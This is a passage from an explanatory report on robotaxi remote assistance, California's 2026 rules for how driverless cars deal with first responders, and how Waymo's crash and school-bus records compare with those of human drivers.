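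City staff had trouble reaching Waymo as well. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March that dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher had waited on hold for 53 minutes, The Voice of San Francisco reported. California has since required companies to respond to such calls within 30 seconds.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's timeline partly supports this, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. A Waymo manager told the March hearing that the company let trips continue at first because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. But the software also contributed, because it made the cars wait for confirmation at many of those intersections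 when they could have crossed by following the four-way-stop rule.

### How a surge overwhelms the agents

Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request for help an hour, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each one. The requests add up to 30,000 seconds of work an hour, which keeps about 8 agents busy on average. Requests sometimes bunch together by chance, but 15 agents would be enough to prevent a backlog about 99 percent of the time.

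Now suppose each car asks every five minutes, 12 times as often. Answering every request immediately would keep 100 agents busy. If only 70 are available, they can give 8,400 answers an hour, so each car gets an answer about every seven minutes instead of every five and spends the extra two minutes or so waiting in line. Cars also stand still while agents work on their answers, so about 37 percent of the fleet would be stopped at any moment.

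| | Ordinary hour | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car | 1 an hour | 1 every 5 minutes |
| Agents needed on average | 8 | 100 |
| Wait in line with 70 agents | Almost none | About 2 minutes |
| Share of cars standing still for an answer | Under 1% | About 37% |

These numbers are illustrative, and Waymo has not published the request rates from December 20. The example also assumes that all 70 agents serve these 1,000 cars, although Waymo's agents support its whole fleet.

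Emergencies cause surges in requests for remote help because many cars encounter the same problem at once. On an ordinary day, one car might encounter an odd set of cones and another a double-parked truck, and the requests are spread fairly evenly over the hours, so a shared pool of agents works well. In a blackout, every car in the district encounters one dark traffic signal after another.

A surge in requests can also lead to more requests, because cars waiting for answers block traffic and the jams create more situations where cars need help. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during the outage. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if agents treat each car separately. Emergency questions may also take longer to answer. If the average time doubled to a minute, the surge in the example would keep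 200 agents busy.

Adding remote staff can't help if a car loses its connection to them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of cars frozen. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over without a connection. In its account of the outage, Waymo blames the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections.

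Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Both changes should help in another power failure because they address the shared cause of the requests instead of handling each one separately. After an earthquake, cars would also send requests about rubble, damaged bridges and people directing traffic by hand, and marking a region as blacked out would prevent few of those.

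Waymo kept expanding after the outage. In May 2026, the state asked the company how it would protect riders during major disruptions. On August 14, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved service in more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks, but the Commission's staff ruled that the DMV was responsible for road safety.

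### The Senate inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on February 3, 2026. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo argued that the raw number was not material to understanding how its system performs. May Mobility replied that companies measure help differently, so comparisons could mislead.

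The companies have a point, because a low rate of requests can mean either that a car is capable or that it fails to notice when it needs help. But this is a reason to publish more data, such as how often advice changes what the car does, how often the advice is wrong, and how long cars wait during the worst hours. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. The drop suggests the software got better at avoiding them, but these percentages don't show how many interactions remain.

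The report also criticizes Waymo for being the only company with agents overseas, and for not requiring those agents to hold US driver's licenses. Waymo replies that the agents hold Philippine licenses, have clean driving records and train on local American road rules. The concern is reasonable, because someone unfamiliar with American school buses could misjudge one, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in January was in Michigan.

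| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay in milliseconds | Can they drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
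| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

The report treats these delays as a serious danger, citing research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, though it acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote advice. A tenth of a second makes little difference to a car that is already stopped, and a two-minute wait for a free agent is about 500 times as long as Waymo's delay from abroad. The report would have been more useful if it had focused on those waits.

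Its strongest criticism is of the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard works much better against physical hazards than social ones. The software can check a proposed path against what its sensors detect, as the car did with the cyclist, but on East Oltorf Street it had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer about the bus's signals.

Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that a car could count as Level 2 during the few seconds it waits for help, which would make a person responsible for supervising it. Waymo denies that its agents drive, and industry standards distinguish advice from driving. Still, when a stopped car moves because an agent said "No", the agent has made the important decision, regardless of their legal status.

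Markey's office said he would introduce legislation on the location and qualifications of remote staff, on delays and on reporting. Until Congress acts, most of the detailed rules will come from the states.

### California's standards for remote staff

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the rules set licensing qualifications and permit and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The California DMV (2025) had proposed applying the same staff requirements to commercial fleets as to test fleets.

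California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7* requires a company that wants to run cars without a driver to describe its remote operations in its safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough. The description must cover what triggers a request, how long responses take, what data the remote assistant receives and how the company trains its staff. It must also give the average and maximum signal delay, and the tests the company ran to show that its operations can cope with these delays.

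These requirements address several of the weaknesses that the outage and the school bus exposed. For example, a regulator could ask whether the stated response times would hold if every car in a city requested help at once. But the list does not include how often agents give wrong answers or how often cars fail to request help when they should. The second figure is harder to obtain because the agents' logs contain only the requests that cars made. A company would have to search its driving records for scenes in which a person would have wanted help but the car drove on.

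## What can police, firefighters and cities do about a driverless car?

When a driverless car misreads a scene and doesn't ask for help, the police officers and firefighters it is obstructing are often the first to notice. They can speak to the company, move the car themselves, tell the company to keep its fleet out of the area, or report the car afterwards. All of these steps take time, and emergency crews have little of it. Since July 2026, California law has set time limits for some of these steps.

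### An encounter from the responder's side

Each company explains these options in an interaction plan, a manual for first responders that California has required since 2018. Waymo publishes guides for two vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai, with separate versions for California. Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) covers the Jaguar and includes material from Jaguar's instructions for rescue crews. It is written for readers who already know how to deal safely with a damaged vehicle.

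The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a June hearing, lists what a plan must now cover. The plan must include pictures or some other means of identifying the car. A Waymo car is easy to recognize by the sensors on its roof, but it is harder to tell whether a stopped one is about to move, so the plan must also explain how to approach the car safely and how to check whether the software is driving.

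The responder then has to reach the company, either on an emergency phone line or through a voice link in the car. A caller has to explain which of several thousand cars is in the way. Using the voice link probably avoids that, but the responder has to stand next to the car, possibly beside a running fire pump.

Once connected, the responder can ask a remote worker to keep the car still or get it moving. FireRescue1 described body camera footage from Phoenix that shows an officer on the phone with a Waymo representative as a Waymo car moves out of an intersection. Waymo said inconsistent construction signs had confused the car.

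If talking doesn't work, a responder may be able to take over. Some cars have an override system that lets someone on the spot take control. The plan must explain how to immobilize such a car and how to drive or remove it, with or without the company's help. In Austin, a police officer took control of a Waymo car and drove it into a parking garage. Nobody can drive Zoox's robotaxi by hand because it has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company has to get it moving or a truck has to tow it. After a crash, crews may also need to cut the car's electrical power, and the plan must show them where and how.

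Passengers complicate each of these steps. They may be asleep, drunk or frightened, and they usually know no more than the officer about how to control the car. California requires the company to have a way to talk to them. Before helping anyone out, a responder should make sure the car can't drive off. If an armed suspect is nearby, it may be safer to leave the passengers inside and get the car away.

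Few responders will have the manual with them when they need it. The Culver City Police Department's training bulletin *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024) refers officers to a guidebook in the watch commander's office. An officer who sees a car rolling toward a fire hose has to remember the steps or get them from the company.

### California's time limits

The limits come from Assembly Bill 1777, which California's legislature passed in 2024 after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns about driverless cars. Its section on emergencies took effect on July 1, 2026 (Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, 2024). The DMV included matching duties for commercial fleets in the rules it adopted on April 28 (California DMV's *Order to Adopt*).

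| Subject | What the company must do | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Answer within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on public roads | How soon the car must move |
| Voice link in the car | Connect a responder to a remote worker within 30 seconds | How soon the car must move |
| Manual override | Give police and firefighters access and training | Cars that have no override |
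| Interaction plan | Update it every year | How responders learn what has changed |
| Emergency geofencing message | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | When the last car must be gone |
| Notice of noncompliance | Send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review | The penalty |

Both 30-second limits cover the time it takes to reach a person, so a company could answer in 20 seconds, take eight minutes to move the car, and still meet them. When a Waymo car blocked a San Francisco fire station in June 2023, switching it to manual mode took over eight minutes.

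The remote worker must have "situational awareness" of the car and some power over it. This should prevent a repeat of the Webster Street case, in which the intercom attendant could not move a car that was blocking a fire truck. But the statute lists three powers joined by "or": to immobilize the car, to let a responder move it, or to make it move as the responder directs. On a strict reading, the power to immobilize the car would be enough, even though it would not help an ambulance stuck behind it. The DMV might well reject that reading, but clearer wording would have ruled it out.

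The April rules allow driverless trucks on California's roads for the first time. The statute exempts commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds from the requirements for a voice link and override access, although a truck stopped across a street blocks more of it than a taxi does. The DMV can add requirements for trucks after consulting the Highway Patrol.

A company must certify that it complies with the duties on phone lines, voice links and overrides before the DMV will renew its permit or let it expand. But the public will have little evidence of how quickly companies answer calls, because the adopted rules don't require commercial fleets to include answering times in their regular reports. SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, had asked the DMV to collect monthly figures on how many calls reached a suitable person within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes.

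During the San Francisco power outage in December 2025, one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, more than 100 times the new limit. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed its answers on the first responder hotline. If the same staff handle both, a company will be slowest to answer responders in the emergencies that affect the most cars. To meet the limit in another outage, it would need staff who answer only the hotline, or a rule that responders' calls come first.

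### What has to happen within two minutes?

An emergency geofencing message directs driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. A dispatcher, police officer or other first responder can send one by any commonly available means and identify the area by address, intersection or coordinates. The message must include how long the closure will last, and the official can extend the closure later.

The statute requires the company, "within two minutes of receiving" the message, to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. It sets no deadline for the cars to leave.

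Some reports describe a much stronger rule. Gadget Review's *California Cops Can Finally Ticket Driverless Cars*, for example, refers to "two-minute clearance mandates". The California DMV's regulation is easy to misread this way, because "within two minutes" follows "leave or avoid an identified area" and could apply to the leaving. In the statute, the same words open the sentence and can only apply to the company's order. The DMV's press announcement adds to the confusion by saying that any car already inside the zone "must exit".

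While the DMV was writing the rules, commenters disputed what this provision required of companies. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they objected that the draft definition of "avoidance area", the zone named in a message, was inconsistent with the statute and went beyond it. The DMV agreed and rewrote the definition to refer to the company's duty to issue a direction, for as long as the official specifies. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* gives the same explanation for the change, which the DMV made in the revision it published in December 2025. The earlier draft had presumably defined the zone by what the cars had to do, which would have made the company answerable for the result.

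The DMV had little choice about this, since a regulation can't easily require more than the statute behind it. There is also a practical reason for the weaker duty. A car may be boxed in by traffic, or its only way out may be across a fire hose. If a company were penalized for every car still inside after two minutes, it might push its cars to leave by routes that a careful driver would refuse.

But firefighters need the street clear, and cars take time to leave after they are ordered out. Suppose the zone has a radius of 1,000 feet, the distance Austin uses. A car driving straight out from the center at 15 mph needs about 45 seconds to reach the edge. If the company uses its full two minutes, the car leaves nearly three minutes after the message arrives, even with no traffic or red lights. On a crowded street it could take much longer. The DMV could keep the deadline and measure how long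 clearing takes by asking companies to report when the last car left each zone.

The DMV said in its announcement that it could restrict or suspend a company's permit if the company's cars violate a closure, depending on the circumstances. A company therefore still risks these penalties if it sends its order on time but its cars regularly fail to follow it.

People may be tempted to fake a message that can clear driverless cars from several blocks, and the statute doesn't specify how a company should check who sent it. But officials notify the company before they start sending messages, and the company then has 30 business days to give them the information they need. This gives both sides a chance to agree on a trusted channel. An order sent through that channel can be much better evidence of authority than a hand signal from someone in a reflective vest.

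### Reporting a car that has no driver

Police normally issue traffic tickets to drivers. In the Phoenix case, the police dispatch record reads "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER", according to FireRescue1. In California, an officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can instead issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The hearing paper gives January 1, 2026 as the starting date for these notices, but the regulation gives July 1.

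The officer writes a notice recording the alleged violation, the time and place, the license plate, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car where the company keeps the registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company employee who comes to the scene. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous. A company that misses either deadline can lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

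After a traffic stop, the police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department depends on the company to report itself. The Assembly's paper criticizes this arrangement, but the criticism applies only to traffic stops. When an officer issues a notice in any other circumstances, the regulation requires the officer to send copies to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours. Many emergencies would fall under this requirement, since an officer escorting a firefighter or responding to a shooting is unlikely to pull the car over and fill in a form.

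A notice carries no set fine. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told the Miami Herald that the department reviews each incident, investigates if necessary, and decides what the company has to correct. According to the Assembly's paper, a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their license.

The lack of a fine may matter less than it seems, because a few hundred dollars would have little effect on a company with thousands of cars. Since all of those cars may share the same fault, the DMV could do much more by using a set of notices to identify it and then restricting the fleet. But this depends on the DMV looking for patterns and acting on them, and the regulation does not require it to respond.

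The DMV can also demand data about an incident. Its examples include speed, steering and braking commands, and camera footage marked with the objects the software was tracking. These would show what the car did and which objects it detected, but not necessarily whether it recognized one of them as a police officer. The examples also include audio and video from the start of the traffic stop onward, which would leave out the violation that led to the stop. Since these are only examples, the DMV could also ask for earlier footage and for how the software classified the people in it.

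Some of the worst behavior may not qualify for a notice. The taxi in Los Angeles drove past an arrest on a road that the police had not yet closed, so an officer there might have struggled to identify a law it had broken.

### The first months under the new rules

There appears to be no public count of the notices or geofencing messages issued since July 2026. The DMV should be able to count the notices, because companies have to forward them. Geofencing messages go from local officials to companies, and the rules for commercial fleets don't require companies to report them, so someone would have to collect the numbers from each city or company. Without those numbers, it is impossible to tell whether dispatchers use the new power or whether the cars follow the messages.

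Starting with the third quarter of 2026, companies must report each "immobilization" and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene. Those figures could also help, but a stop counts only if the car can't continue and someone has to retrieve or drive it. By that definition, fewer than 64 of the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco outage would have counted, because in all the others the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The cars that held up ambulances at Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin probably wouldn't have counted either, because they moved once responders had reached Waymo's remote staff.

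The first public trouble came on July 4, three days after the new powers took effect. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED (2026) reported. Waymo said some cars' batteries had died in the heavy traffic, and tow trucks removed several of them (KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026)).

None of the new powers fits this case well. A remote worker who answers in 30 seconds can't move a car with a dead battery. The city also couldn't easily have used a geofencing message to keep the cars away beforehand, because the statute defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" and the fireworks were scheduled. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough".

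Before April, the DMV's regulations let it only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. After Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in the company's fleet in August 2023. It can now limit the number of cars a company runs, their hours, or the areas and types of road they use, and it can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The November ban on Waymo's freeway driving is a restriction of this kind, and the DMV used the same phrase to justify it, according to the Associated Press. It isn't clear whether any notice of noncompliance contributed to that decision.

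### Texas, Germany and Britain

Texas cities have much less power over driverless cars. Senate Bill 2205, passed in 2017, bars cities from regulating them, so Austin's 1,000-foot zones are only requests. Waymo says it now matches or exceeds them, but it could change its rules again without breaking the law.

Texas dealt with tickets before California did. Senate Bill 2205 treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator under traffic law, so the state never needed a special notice for driverless cars.

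Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, added a state permit for companies that want to run driverless cars commercially. A company must give the state a plan that explains how responders can reach a support specialist, tell whether the car is driving itself, and remove or tow it. The state can suspend or restrict a permit if a company's cars endanger the public. The law has no equivalent of California's 30-second and two-minute limits. Texas had also sponsored a study of what responders need, *Identification of Needs and Strategies for First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, which began in September 2023.

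Germany gives more of the responsibility to a specific person. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for each driverless vehicle, who need not be on board. The supervisor must be able to switch off the driving system and approve maneuvers that the vehicle proposes. If the vehicle makes a safe stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take the steps needed to keep traffic safe. This duty applies even if no police officer calls, whereas most of California's duties begin when a responder makes contact. German law requires a response "without delay" but sets no limit in seconds, so people could dispute whether a supervisor was too slow. The German system has also been tested far less than California's, because few driverless vehicles run in Germany.

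Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a license for companies that operate cars with nobody in charge on board. It also creates inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. Their findings could provide evidence that is often missing from the American cases. The Act also lets ministers require local authorities to supply digital data about traffic restrictions, including temporary closures. This data would be more helpful at planned roadworks than at an arrest that began a minute ago. Much of the Act still depended on further regulations when Parliament passed it, and the government later aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

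### Which incidents last long enough for a call?

The taxi in Los Angeles drove away from the arrest within 15 seconds. A company could therefore meet California's current 30-second limit on answering times and still answer too late, and no realistic limit would be short enough.

The table compares five incidents with California's limits, although the statute applied to only one of them.

| Incident | How long the car was in the way | A call answered in 30 seconds | A geofencing message |
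|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles arrest, 2025 | At most 15 seconds | Too late | Useful only if sent before the car arrived |
| Nueces Street, Austin, 2026 | About 90 seconds after an officer arrived, or longer | Might help, but driving the car away was also quick | Could have kept the car away |
| Sixth and Guadalupe, Austin, 2026 | Several minutes | Would help, as contact with Waymo did in the end | Could have kept most of the cars away |
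| Engine 2's station, San Francisco, June 7, 2023 | Over eight minutes | Would help if the worker could move the car | Little use for a car that is already stuck |
| San Francisco fireworks, 2026 | Hours | Little use for a car with a dead battery | Probably not allowed for a planned event |

A geofencing message can work even when each encounter is short, if the emergency has been going on long enough before a car arrives. In Austin the gunman opened fire at 1:58 a.m., and the car was blocking the ambulance on Nueces Street at about 2:06. If a dispatcher had sent a message at 2:02 under a rule like California's, the company would have had to direct its fleet away from the area by 2:04. The car would then have needed to receive the order and find another route within about two minutes.

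Sending a message at 2:02 would be hard, though, because four minutes into a mass shooting a dispatcher is answering frightened callers and sending ambulances. If several companies operate in the city, the dispatcher may have to notify each of them. A dispatch system could instead send the messages automatically whenever someone logs a shooting or a large fire. California's statute seems to allow this, since it permits any commonly available means of communication. Some of the automatic closures would turn out to be unnecessary, but they would only make a few taxis take a detour.

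Even an automatic message may come too late for a sudden arrest, because the police may not know where a chase will end until the suspect stops. If the arrest lasts ten minutes, a message can protect most of it, but a car that arrives in the first two minutes has to recognize the danger itself. The same is true of a traffic break, because the dangerous stretch of road moves with the patrol cars.

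### Whose job is it to move the car?

Responders object that these protocols give them another task when they have the least time for it. People who arrive at an emergency scene are "not bringing extra people", according to a remark in Transport Topics (2026). If one member of a two-person ambulance crew has to deal with a car, only the other can treat patients. The SFCTA reports that officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing in San Francisco that first responders were being relied on too heavily to remove disabled cars. Waymo's representatives also acknowledged the officials' position that responders should stay focused on emergencies.

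The companies mostly respond by pointing to training. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, at over 150 agencies, and that its outreach team has more than 120 years of combined experience in emergency work. It has also worked with GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, to create an online course for police, firefighters, medical crews and tow-truck operators.

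That is a serious effort, but it averages about 230 people per agency, and the Los Angeles Police Department alone has more than 8,000 officers. Trained responders may go months without handling a driverless car, and the next one may come from another company with different controls. Training makes responders faster at dealing with the cars, but it doesn't answer their main objection, which is that the company should be doing that job.

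Hotlines and voice links answer the objection better because the company does part of the work, but a responder still has to notice the problem, contact the company and explain it. Company staff sent to the scene could take over the task, but they can't reach most blockages within a few minutes. Until they arrive, either someone moves the car remotely or the responder moves it. If companies want responders to do less, their remote staff need a quick way to get a stopped car out of the road, which brings the risks of remote driving.

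San Francisco's fire chief had already told state regulators in 2023 that this was not her department's job. By July 2026 the federal government largely agreed. The head of NHTSA wrote in the agency's letter to developers about interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026) that driverless cars must "get out of the way". The agency threatened to use its enforcement powers against companies that failed to address significant safety concerns. Axios noted that a human driver who impedes an emergency crew can be fined or jailed, but it was unclear what penalty NHTSA would impose on a company.

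In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would make the duties national. The bill would require NHTSA to set minimum safety standards for how driverless cars interact with first responders, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, and KQED reports that it covers hotlines and training. A national standard could spare responders from learning a different procedure for each company, and it would give cities such as Austin more than a voluntary promise to rely on. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, Mullin will have to introduce it again.

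## How do driverless cars compare with human drivers in these situations?

Special rules for driverless cars are easier to justify if the cars cause more trouble than the human drivers they replace. In ordinary traffic, they have far fewer injury crashes. Waymo has published crash data for 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95 percent lower, and the rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was 93 percent lower. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault.

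The human figure comes from police reports. Waymo raises it to allow for the third or so of injury crashes that police never hear about, and weights it toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The figure includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. So Waymo has shown that its cars crash less than the actual mix of drivers on the road, but not that they crash less than a sober, attentive driver.

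*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, supports the main result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The exception was Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

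### What a crash rate misses

Mishandling a social hazard hardly affects these figures because it usually doesn't cause a collision. For example, a car that delays an ambulance may contribute to a death without hitting anyone. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) makes a similar point about passengers, whose ride can go badly wrong even if the car hits nothing.

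Waymo's method also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. In San Francisco, a fire engine hit a parked car after a Cruise car drove toward the firefighter guiding the engine. Waymo's method would not count that crash against the driverless car. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway closures and the traffic break on Interstate 280.

Even a very poor safety record around school buses would barely change Waymo's overall comparison with human drivers. At its reported rate, Waymo would have had about 182 injury crashes over the whole period, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers. If a child had been injured each of the 26 times a Waymo car is known to have passed a school bus in Austin, the total would have been 208, and Waymo could still have reported 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82 percent.

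None of Waymo's school bus passes caused a collision, as the company often points out, but even bad drivers would be expected to have no collisions in so few passes. Human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses roughly 40 million times a year. From 2014 to 2023, 36 children were killed near school buses, or about one for every 11 million illegal passes. Injuries are more common than deaths, but 26 passes are still far too few to show whether Waymo's are less dangerous than those of human drivers.

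### Does a good average excuse a specific failure?

When Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, the company had a serious argument for refusing, because the suspension could easily have led to more injuries than it prevented. Suppose it had removed 100,000 miles of driving a week, and human drivers had taken over all of them. At the rates Waymo gives for Austin, 0.52 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.25 for human drivers, there would have been about one extra injury crash a month. The suspension would have prevented about six illegal passes of school buses a month at the fall 2025 rate, but most such passes hurt nobody.

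This estimate depends on Waymo's large advantage in Austin, which IIHS did not find in its small early sample. It also assumes that a Waymo car's pass is no more dangerous than a typical human driver's, which is doubtful when the car pulls away while a student is still crossing.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation, not just on average. A person ticketed for passing a school bus can't get out of the ticket by showing that they rarely crash.

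Koopman also suggests measures less drastic than a full suspension. Waymo could route its cars away from scheduled bus stops, whose times school districts publish, or have the cars treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading children. These measures would preserve most of the reduction in crashes and add a few minutes to passengers' trips. So the crash record is a good argument against taking the cars off the road for eight hours a day, but not against keeping them away from school buses until the cars can handle those encounters.

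### How often do people pass stopped school buses?

Illegal school bus passing is the only social hazard with extensive figures on human drivers. The figures come mainly from the *National Stop Arm Violation Count*, a survey by NASDPTS, an association of state school transportation directors, in which bus drivers count the vehicles that pass them illegally on a single day. According to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, ‘Still Too Many’*, 101,334 bus drivers, about 26 percent of the national total, took part in the 2025–26 school year and counted 56,024 illegal passes.

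School Bus Fleet (2026) reports a resulting national estimate of 38.4 million passes a year, 2.3 percent lower than the year before. Scaling the one-day count up to all bus drivers and 180 school days gives nearly the same number, so the estimate depends on the survey day and the participating drivers being typical.

That is about one illegal pass for every two buses each day. Texas had a higher rate, 1.3 passes per bus on the survey day in April 2024, according to TexEdNews' *Survey*.

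Austin's cameras allow a more direct comparison because they record human drivers and Waymo cars in the same way. In a column for School Transportation News, Jim Harris reports about 8,000 illegal passes between mid-August 2025 and February 10, 2026. Waymo's cars made 25 of them, or about 0.3 percent, but they were also a tiny share of the traffic.

Harris compares the share of vehicles that passed a bus. Based on 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin and just over 100 Waymo cars, he finds that about one ordinary vehicle in 263 did so, compared with one Waymo car in four, making Waymo's rate 65 times as high. Koopman makes a similar comparison using 200 Waymo cars and only the part of the city that the district serves. He gets about 12 percent for Waymo and 1 percent for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 12 times as high.

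Both ratios overstate how poorly the cars drive, because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day. In early 2026, Waymo's cars averaged about 1,300 miles a week each, roughly six times as far as a typical American car. Per mile, Koopman's ratio falls from 12 to about 2, and Harris's from 65 to about 11.

### Why encounters are the right denominator

A fair rate would divide the number of illegal passes by the number of times a driver met a stopped school bus with its signals on and was free to pass it. This would leave out drivers stuck behind a stopped car, who can't pass the bus illegally. Dividing by miles would be misleading because some drivers meet school buses far more often than others. A robotaxi that operates at night covers many miles without meeting one, while a parent on the morning school run may meet two in a mile.

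Waymo apparently counts its cars' encounters with school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a January 2026 statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who wrote that the company's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Peña was confident that they did better than human drivers but gave no rate. He also did not define an encounter, which could include driving past a parked bus with its lights off.

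Outsiders can only guess, and reasonable guesses give very different answers. The estimate here assumes that Austin has 8 percent of Waymo's encounters because it accounts for about 8 percent of the company's driverless miles. In the fall of 2025, the district was recording about 1.5 passes a week by Waymo cars and roughly 360 by all drivers. For human drivers, the estimate assumes that each of the district's 519 buses makes 20 stops per school day with its signals on.

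| Drivers | Further assumption | Illegal passes per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, best case | 9,000 encounters a week nationally, all with signals on | 2 |
| Waymo, worst case | 2,000 encounters a week nationally, a fifth with signals on | 47 |
| People, best case | Five drivers have to stop each time | 1.4 |
| People, worst case | One driver has to stop each time | 7 |

On these assumptions, Waymo's cars could have been three times better than human drivers in the fall of that year, or more than 30 times worse. Peña's claim could be true, but nobody outside the company can check it without knowing how many encounters there were and what counts as one. The cars have probably improved since then. St-Pierre also reports no citations since March. If that means there were no illegal passes either, the cars may now do better than people.

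For other social hazards, there appears to be no national count of human failures, such as blocking ambulances, driving over fire hoses or ignoring an officer's hand signals. San Francisco's 55 fire department reports from 2023 covered only driverless cars. People make such mistakes too, and on January 12, 2026, five human drivers passed the same school bus in Austin as the Waymo car. But nobody can say whether a human driver is more or less likely than a robotaxi to get in a fire crew's way.

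### What the public records leave out

Public records capture failures that someone was looking for. Austin's school district had cameras on its buses, but it searched the footage for Waymo cars only after the Atlanta case became public. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that the bus drivers had not reported Waymo cars passing their buses, so without the cameras the district might have reported no violations.

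This makes other cities' figures hard to interpret. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented violations around its buses, although Waymo has driven about three times as many miles in Los Angeles as in Austin. The cars may have behaved better there, or there may have been less footage to search. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the software release that Waymo blames. MnDOT, Minnesota's transportation department, found that violations by human drivers are also significantly underreported in that state.

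Austin's public dashboard covers a wider range of incidents, but The Austin Chronicle notes that the 248 reports it had logged by late April 2026 are unverified. The dashboard also includes only incidents that someone chose to report. It is useful for spotting new kinds of failure, but not for judging whether the cars are getting better, because the number of reports also rises when the fleet grows or a viral video prompts more people to submit them.

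The main federal source of data is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The reports record how badly anyone was hurt and whether airbags deployed. If a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, the company doesn't have to file a report, because there was no crash. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation, it had only one report of such a pass.

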